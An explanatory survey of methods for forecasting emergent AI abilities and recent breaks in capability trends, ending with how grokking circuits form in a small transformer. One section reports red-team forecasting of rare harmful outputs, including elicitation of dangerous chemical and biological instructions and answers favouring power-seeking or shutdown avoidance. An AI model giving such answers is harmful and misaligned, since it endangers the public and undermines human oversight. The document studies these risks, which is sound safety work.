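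A common explanation for emergence is that a task has several steps and a model must get all of them right. Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that this would make improvement slow rather than accelerate as models grow, because early progress comes from the easier steps and the hardest one then limits performance. They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits that can each solve the task, and that the best one at any given size determines the result.

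A made-up example shows why this would be a problem for forecasters. Suppose that circuit A starts out better but improves slowly (c = 8, α = 0.3), while circuit B starts out far worse and improves quickly (c = 40, α = 1):

| Relative model size | Pass rate with circuit A | Pass rate with circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 3% | 8% |
| 64 | 10% | 54% |

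Someone who measured only the two smallest models would see circuit A's results and forecast 10 per cent at size 64, but the true figure would be 54 per cent. More sampling would not help much, because circuit B accounts for only about one success in a hundred at size 4.

Although the researchers had just shown how much can be forecast without understanding how models work, they conclude that accurate forecasts of accelerated emergence will require a better understanding. Their evidence for this is thin. A formula with two circuits fits the curves better than the usual one, but a formula with more adjustable constants would be expected to, and they did not look for the circuits inside their models. PassUntil also detected the improvement in small models, so it could still have provided a warning that the ability was coming, even if the forecast would have put its arrival too late.

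### Bringing the break forward by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start from models that perform at chance on a task and ask when a better model will do more than guess. They use fine-tuning, which is a short period of further training on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage of general training, than models that only see a few examples in a prompt. The more fine-tuning examples they get, the earlier this happens. The method uses this regularity in five steps:

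1. Take checkpoints from the training run of a small model that has not yet acquired the ability.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, D.
3. For each D, describe the results as a flat line followed by a slope: score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B. Here B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise.
4. Fit an "emergence law" for how this point moves with the number of examples: E = k (log D)^α + C.
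5. Follow the law down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model will acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

In practice, a single fit covers the third and fourth steps. The answer is a loss, which an ordinary scaling law can convert into computing power.

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared. They removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast still worked. On MMLU, it worked with models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for math word problems, 2.3 for CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

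This gives advance warning of a break from outputs alone, but much less than forecasters can get once an ability has appeared. OpenAI reported predicting some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with 1,000 times less computing power, and Snell and colleagues say their own results fall far short of that.

The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also fairly generous, as their most ambitious forecast shows. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, almost never solved problems from APPS, a difficult programming test. The emergence law predicted a break at about 0.15 nats below the largest model's loss. Closing that small gap would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No such model existed, so the forecast could not be checked.

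The larger models learned all four tasks in the main test, so the experiment measured lead time but not false alarms.

In 2025, *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applied the same idea to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects. Fine-tuning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters raised their success rate from 5 per cent to as much as 44 per cent. The emergence law accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in one model's results and 99 per cent in the other's. The law therefore fits small fine-tuned models well, but this is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a larger model.

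Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning moves the break. Snell and colleagues ask whether it speeds up a change that would have happened inside the model anyway, or reveals an ability that is already there. Their forecasts worked without an answer, but having one might help explain why the method works twice as far ahead on some tasks as on others, and where it will fail.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

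An average score can also stay flat because opposite trends cancel out. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) compared 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, with the questions sorted by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on hard questions got worse before it got better, while performance on easy questions improved, declined and then improved again. The average barely moved until performance on the easy questions began to improve for the second time.

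One of the hard questions asks how heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models assigned a probability of 29 per cent to the option that would be right without "doesn't", and 18 per cent to the correct one. A model that gets better at physics but still overlooks the negation will do worse on this question until it learns to account for the negation.

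Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and scores each group on a continuous measure, the probability that models give to the correct option. It then fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, extends both to larger models, and averages them. It converts this average into accuracy using the relation between the two measures in the smaller models.

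On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, which a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed. On arithmetic, the standard curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration, which Slice-and-Sandwich predicted. Slice-and-Sandwich also did well on the third test, a set of questions in Persian.

However, these forecasts relied partly on hindsight. Wu and Lo chose the take-off point by eye from the full results, and that choice decided which models counted as "before". They also picked the type of curve for each group after seeing how easy and hard questions behave. A forecaster working at the time would have known neither. Looking for opposing trends is still useful, because it can reveal changes that a flat average hides and takes almost no effort to try.

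### Forecasting rare behaviour in a finished model

A finished model can surprise its developers too, because people use it so much. A test of a thousand queries may produce no harmful responses, even if billions of real queries later produce many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such failures from the small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with the behaviour in question. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has a small chance of producing that behaviour.

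Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the most dangerous queries. They convert each probability p into the score −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. If the relationship is a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds a fixed amount to the highest score expected.

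Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

In one test, researchers generated queries asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, some of which used only 100 queries, they did so 72 per cent of the time. A forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance. Theirs were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell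 curve to all the scores.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the instructions given to the model. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average.

Unlike the breaks discussed so far, these forecasts concern a model that doesn't change, so they can't predict what a larger model will do, or what the same model will do after more training. They also assume that future queries will resemble the ones in the test, which isn't true when a determined attacker adapts to the model. But the approach shares PassUntil's main idea that a behaviour that has never appeared in a test can still have a measurable probability, and that this probability can follow a trend.

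### An equation for when induction heads form

The most striking forecast of a break within a training run uses only two settings that developers choose before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes and context sizes. The batch size, B, is the number of text passages that a model processes between updates to its weights. The context size, C, is the length of each passage in tokens. They recorded when induction heads appeared and fitted this equation for N, the number of training tokens up to that point:

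N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For a batch of 1,024 passages and a context of 2,048 tokens, the three factors are about 574,000, 78.8 and 18.1, which multiply to about 0.82 billion tokens. Each update uses about 2.1 million tokens (1,024 × 2,048), so the induction heads should appear after roughly 390 updates.

Because the exponents are below 1, induction heads form after more tokens but fewer updates when the batch is larger. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent and cuts the number of updates by 23 per cent. For a batch of 16 and a context of 128, the equation predicts that induction heads form after 21 million tokens, or about 10,000 updates. Earlier studies reported them forming after anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens, and differences in batch size and context length may explain much of that spread.

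The equation omits model size because it made no significant difference across models ranging from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Aoyama and colleagues trained the models with up to 350 million parameters themselves and used saved checkpoints of existing models for the rest. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, and the equation also fit six of the configurations well for each of three random seeds. The equation therefore describes the runs closely and the pattern is stable, but forecasting a new set of runs would be a stricter test.

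The formula uses nothing from a model's weights or activations, and the forecast can be made before training starts. This counts strongly against the claim that forecasting a break always requires mechanistic evidence from the run itself.

However, mechanistic work defined the event. Aoyama and colleagues dated it with the attention score that Olsson and colleagues had used to identify induction heads. It could also be dated from behaviour, since the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences jumps at around the same time or slightly later. But people regard this test as a sign of an important change inside the model only because of mechanistic research.

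The equation also predicts when induction heads will form, but not whether they will. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16, it predicts that they will form after about 9 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues trained a model with those settings on a billion tokens, and no induction heads appeared, which is a false alarm in Howe's terms. The equation would also give a false alarm on Howe's blocked runs, because it doesn't account for whether the training text contains repetition.

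A further experiment dealt with that gap. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied two properties of its repeated pairs. Frequency is how often a token that has already appeared in the passage comes up again. Reliability is how often the same token follows it as before. Induction heads formed when both were high enough, with the boundary at approximately

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

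Reliability has to be about 37 per cent at a frequency of 10 per cent, and about 89 per cent at a frequency of 1 per cent. A forecaster can measure both by counting tokens in the training text. Together, the two formulas could predict whether and when the heads will form, though the researchers fitted the second on artificial text and only for a context of 64 tokens.

Induction heads may be unusually easy to forecast. They form early in training, in nearly every language model with at least two layers, and researchers can reproduce their formation cheaply as often as they like. Researchers can't fit an equation in the same way to an ability that appears once, near the end of a very expensive training run.

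### A named task and an unchanged recipe

All of these methods need someone to name the ability first. PassUntil needs a program to check answers, the emergence law needs hundreds of training examples, and Slice-and-Sandwich needs a set of questions with known answers. Jones and colleagues need a definition of the harmful behaviour and queries that might trigger it.

A long list of candidate tasks would help developers forecast breaks. Wei and colleagues identified dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models of the time performed at chance, and suggested them as likely places for future emergence. Developers could run resampling or fine-tuning on each of these tasks. They could also use simpler tasks as early indicators of harder ones, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. But Wei and colleagues also observed that nobody knows the full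 range of tasks a language model can perform from a prompt, so a list may omit some abilities, and even a good method can't forecast an ability that isn't on the list.

The methods also assume that the training recipe will stay the same. Snell and colleagues compared two series of models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, that differed only in their training text. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the V2 models rose above chance at a higher loss on the same held-out text. The emergence law correctly predicted this difference for MMLU, but only after they fitted it separately to small V2 models. Fitting it to V1 alone would have given the wrong date for V2's rise above chance.

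Changes like this can outweigh differences in scale. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B outperforms GPT-3 on MMLU with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion and less compute, because its developers trained it on more and better-filtered text. A forecast based on the size of GPT-3 models would have put the break far too late.

Even a new way of using an existing model can cause a break in a capability trend. In the results Wei and colleagues collected, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering mathematics problems worked better than asking for the answer directly only once models reached roughly 100 billion parameters. Someone who had tested only direct answers, however many times they sampled them, would have extrapolated a trend that didn't include this gain.

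## What broke the trends of frontier AI since 2024, and who saw it coming?

Three trends in frontier AI have changed pace since 2024. The best scores on broad capability indices began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025 or early 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, after staying nearly flat for almost three years. Analysts measured all three changes after they had started, using test scores, loss figures and interviews with staff.

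### The Epoch index and METR's time horizon

No single test covers several years of progress, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones score near 100 per cent on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing many models and tests on one scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In the version that Epoch AI uses for a companion index of mathematics, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

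σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If a_j is 1, one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a second unit raises it to 88. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests.

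The scale's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The uncertainty about one model's score can therefore equal about half a year of recent progress.

METR, a non-profit, uses a scale with more intuitive units. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, cites a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is how long the tasks take people, and the model may take more or less time.

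The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

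### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in the index to April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points per year before that date and about 15 per year after it. This fit splits the record by date, unlike the fit that compares reasoning models with other models.

Adding a second line to a fit always brings it closer to past data, as one commenter pointed out in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*. Epoch AI addressed this by testing how well eight kinds of curve predicted later scores, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, which for the index ended in June 2024, and measured how far it missed the scores of the next six months. It then added the next release and repeated the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted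 best across the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and the mathematics index.

Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure taken alone. Some of them steepen throughout with no break, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for a lasting change at one date. The best fit also depends on hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release its first one until that September.

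On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, whereas programming and mathematics suit this training well because a computer can check the answers. If so, the new training method improved the skills developers trained for, and the speed-up was less general than it appears from the other three measures. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

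The April date doesn't quite fit the usual explanation, because it is five months before the first reasoning model. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* offers one possible explanation: reinforcement learning was already improving models before it was used to teach them to write long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for its time, and some people suspected then that reinforcement learning was the reason. Alternatively, the date may be imprecise. Epoch AI's fit to the time horizon puts the break in October 2024 and estimates a smaller change, 40 per cent compared with 90 per cent for the index.

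Part of what made the speed-up possible was public by 2022, when researchers knew that writing out intermediate steps helped large models with mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, credits GPT-4 with making such reasoning useful and calls it the starting point for reasoning models, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). A forecaster could therefore have guessed that training models to reason in writing would help, but knowing how much, and when, would have required experiments with the training method or inside knowledge of a company's plans.

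Before developers trained these models with reinforcement learning, researchers could in principle have looked inside them for rudimentary step-by-step reasoning. But prompting had already revealed it, and a small trial of reinforcement learning would have been a more direct way to find out whether training could build on it.

METR noticed the change quickly. In its first report on time horizons, in 2025, it estimated that they had doubled every 7 months since 2019, but added that the pace since 2024 might be a doubling every 3 to 5 months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the faster estimate rested on only six data points, but a later update confirmed it, finding a doubling about every 3.5 months among 2025 models. At that rate, time horizons grow more than 10 times a year, compared with 3.3 times at the old rate. The new trend has held up well. KIberblick reports a doubling time of about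 3.6 months in METR's latest results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Curve fitting did not predict the 2024 break, but it became useful again soon afterwards.

### Could the scale produce the bend?

The size of a point on the index depends on the assumption that success rises with ability along one particular S-shaped curve. Stretching the top of the scale and compressing the bottom would keep the models in the same order but make a straight trend bend upwards. So part of the 2024 acceleration may come from the way the index measures ability.

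Time horizons are measured in a natural unit, time, but equal multiples of time are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how difficulty varies with task length in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When models reach the 2-to-30-minute range, their time horizons would grow faster even if their abilities kept improving at the same rate.

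This can't explain why the horizon kept growing quickly through 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes and each further proportional increase was harder to achieve. But it weakens the argument that the acceleration must be real because two measures show it. Both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers have trained their models on intensively, so they could be distorted in the same way.

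Comparing companies gives better evidence. A distorted scale should bend every company's curve at about the same score. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, reports that the curves bent at different times. OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when its models had reached much higher scores. The data for each company are sparse, but a fault in the scale would not easily produce that pattern.

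### Anthropic's speed-up

The pattern also changes what needs explaining, which is a single speed-up at each company. A chart of the whole industry shows only the best model at each date. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 put it in the lead, so for a while the industry's trend was OpenAI's trend. Anthropic later sped up, also about twofold but from a slightly higher starting rate, and took the lead in turn. Nostalgebraist points out that the frontier did not speed up twice and is not moving four times as fast as it once did.

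The combined trend for several companies can accelerate even when no single company's has. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 10. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate rose towards 10, even though both companies stayed on their own trends.

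Anthropic's speed-up is hard to size. The company computes its own version of the index, using internal tests as well as public ones, and its trend was straight until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of Anthropic's fits, which differ only in where they place the break:

| Model at which the break is placed | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
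|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second fit depends largely on a rise of about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that would have taken six months at the old rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a later set of scores also fits a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. These descriptions lead to quite different forecasts, because a single jump brings future capabilities forward by a fixed number of months, while a steeper slope brings them forward by more each year.

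To examine the question, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees between mid-August and late October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

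Nostalgebraist suggests more simply that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year or so later. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview in the spring partly supports this explanation, since Anthropic attributed the jump to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from AI models.

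Both causes could be at work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes most of the recent speed-up to AI doing more of the research, and some of it to reinforcement learning making progress easier. Future data should help separate the two. If AI help is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the models become better researchers, at least until something else, such as computing power, limits it. With a late gain from reinforcement learning, the trend would more likely steepen once and then continue in a straight line. Nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line so far, but the data are noisy and cover a short period.

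Some warning of this break came at about the time it began. *wunan's Shortform* reproduces remarks that Hjalmar Wijk made on 26 November 2025 about the safety report for a new Claude model. Anthropic had written that the model was close to the top of all its tests of AI research ability. The heaviest users among Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI doubled their productivity. Wijk suspected that these estimates were too high, but he objected that Anthropic had given very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration in the near future. He gave no date or size for such an acceleration, so his warning was not quite a forecast.

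Even people with access to internal data found it hard to say whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

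An internal measure may have added little warning of the speed-up. If AI help caused the speed-up, the warning sign was that existing models were getting better at research, which tests and staff surveys already tracked, though only roughly. If it came from ideas that Anthropic's researchers had in 2025, studying the weights of earlier Claude models would not have revealed those ideas.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss

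The third break is in loss, the quantity that scaling laws were supposed to forecast well. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal figures. They come from models that have finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and have not yet had any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured them on its own source code, which it had kept out of training. KIberblick lists some of the values, with the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

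| Model | Log-perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful written-out reasoning |
| Current models | Under 0.8 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |

From the first row to the last, perplexity falls from about 2.7 to 2.1.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models by release date. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on the fit.

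The slow line, which falls by 0.022 a year, covers an early drop followed by a long plateau. GPT-4's loss was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the line's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Anyone extrapolating the plateau before the 2026 bend would have expected it to continue.

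Some of the bend could come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz says the figures may not correct for a change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer produced longer tokens, each would be harder to predict. That would make the 2024 plateau look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape reflects the choice of test text, since developers now train their models on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of openly available models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the choice made little difference to his results. But OpenAI concedes that its own test set is small.

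The size of this advance is also uncertain because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. If an ideal predictor would still have a loss of 0.60 on this code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss. If an ideal predictor would have a loss of zero, the same drop removed about a sixth.

The simplest explanation is about OpenAI's circumstances. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as was widely known in the industry. Then, in about March 2026, it produced a model internally named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements by human researchers, and used the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Gw offers this as the default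 explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

If gw is right, the scaling law may not have broken. Cotra and Denain's chart plots loss against release date, not computing power or data. If a company stops scaling up for two years and then scales up quickly, the chart will bend sharply even if the scaling law still holds. Figures for the computing power and data behind each model would settle the question. With those figures, OpenAI's own researchers could probably have predicted the new models' loss from small pilot runs, without examining any circuits.

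### Why test scores and loss bent at different times

A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's loss would have missed the 2024 speed-up, because loss hardly moved while test scores began rising faster. In 2026 loss broke from its trend, but according to METR, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break.

METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, in a note that Techkoll describes as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual reports. Models differ in how well they predict each token, which loss measures, and in how effectively they use many output tokens to work on a problem. Using output tokens more effectively can raise test scores while loss stays flat, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. Suppose better use of tokens adds 14 points a year to an index for two years while loss is flat. In the third year it adds 7 points,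 and lower loss adds another 7. The index rises in a straight line even though the loss trend bends sharply in the third year.

This requires one kind of progress to slow just as the other speeds up. That would be a coincidence unless something connects them, such as a company moving staff and computing power from one to the other. The indices may also be too noisy to show a break only a few months old.

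*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their values are not comparable, but the difference in the curves' shapes fits with OpenAI's plateau being a problem specific to OpenAI rather than a limit that every company had reached.

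Even someone who had predicted the new loss would not have known from it what the new models could do. Pachocki recounts that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single internal message thread. The company seems to have learned how good the model was at this by using it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

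Among these events, an internal measure had the best chance of predicting the jump in mathematics. The network existed before anyone used it on open problems, so OpenAI could have compared its checkpoints as the loss fell and looked for a new kind of computation. No published evidence shows whether one formed, or whether many existing skills each became slightly more reliable until long proofs began to succeed. In the second case, counting rare successes on slightly easier problems would probably have given better warning than an internal measure.

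### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would not train past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a specific milestone, and then the next limit would apply. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He prefers loss to ordinary tests because models soon reach top scores on those tests, whereas loss has remained the same measure for years and, in his view, has reliably signaled new abilities.

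Under the proposal, developers would only have to show that they understood a model well enough to examine and monitor whatever appeared. Nobody would have to predict what the model will do at a given loss. A limit on loss is also convenient because a company can estimate a planned model's loss before paying for the full training run.

Pachocki acknowledges that companies measure loss on different text, that loss does not translate into particular abilities, that its lowest achievable value is unknown, and that it does not register gains from written-out reasoning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasizes the last problem in his reply. He writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models on measures such as the Epoch index but hardly changed their loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. He values loss as a research tool and shares the aim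 of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he argues that a complete system of limits would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

Ivanov's results suggest how much progress a limit on loss would miss. He related the index scores of 19 openly available reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, freezing loss would slow progress by about half at most. The effect could be smaller, since companies that could no longer lower their loss would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. They might also find ways to make their loss look worse than it is. As an extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite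 perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

Setting the limits would also involve guesswork. Pachocki expects further abilities that will change the field to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know which ones and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them today. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.76 to that range in roughly five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier pace.

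## Do internal mechanisms form before the behaviour they support?

In small networks trained on a single task, researchers have tracked mechanisms forming long before ordinary tests showed the abilities they support. In models trained on ordinary text, the mechanisms studied so far formed at about the same time as the ability, or only a little earlier. In almost every case, the researchers knew what to look for because someone had already analysed a network that had the ability.

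### How a small transformer learns to add on a clock

The most complete example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, because it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

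The finished network adds by rotating around a circle. For a given frequency k, it treats the number a as the angle 2πka/113, and then works in four steps:

1. It looks up the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching identity for sines. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 if c is correct and is lower otherwise.
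4. It repeats this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. For 100 + 20, frequency 14 alone gives the correct answer, 7, a score of 1, but it also gives 15 a score of 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five, but fell by 70 per cent when they removed all the others, which suggests that the others were mostly noise.

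They then used this account to define two progress measures. For every pair of inputs, the network gives each possible answer a score. A Fourier transform splits the pattern of these scores into waves of different frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the waves the algorithm uses and a constant term. If it is low, the algorithm can do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the algorithm's waves. If it is low, the network can still answer those pairs from memory.

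Applied to checkpoints from the whole run, the two measures reveal three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building the algorithm, but its performance on unseen pairs barely changed because the memorised answers were still interfering. Training also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favoured it and eventually removed the memorised answers. Performance on unseen pairs jumped during this removal, after the algorithm had formed.

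Computing restricted and excluded loss requires only the network's outputs and the five frequencies it uses. But finding those frequencies required studying the finished network, and another run might use different ones. One can compute the sum of the squared weights without knowing the frequencies, and it also fell during circuit formation. But weight decay can shrink weights whether or not a useful circuit is forming, so this fall would have been hard to interpret at the time.

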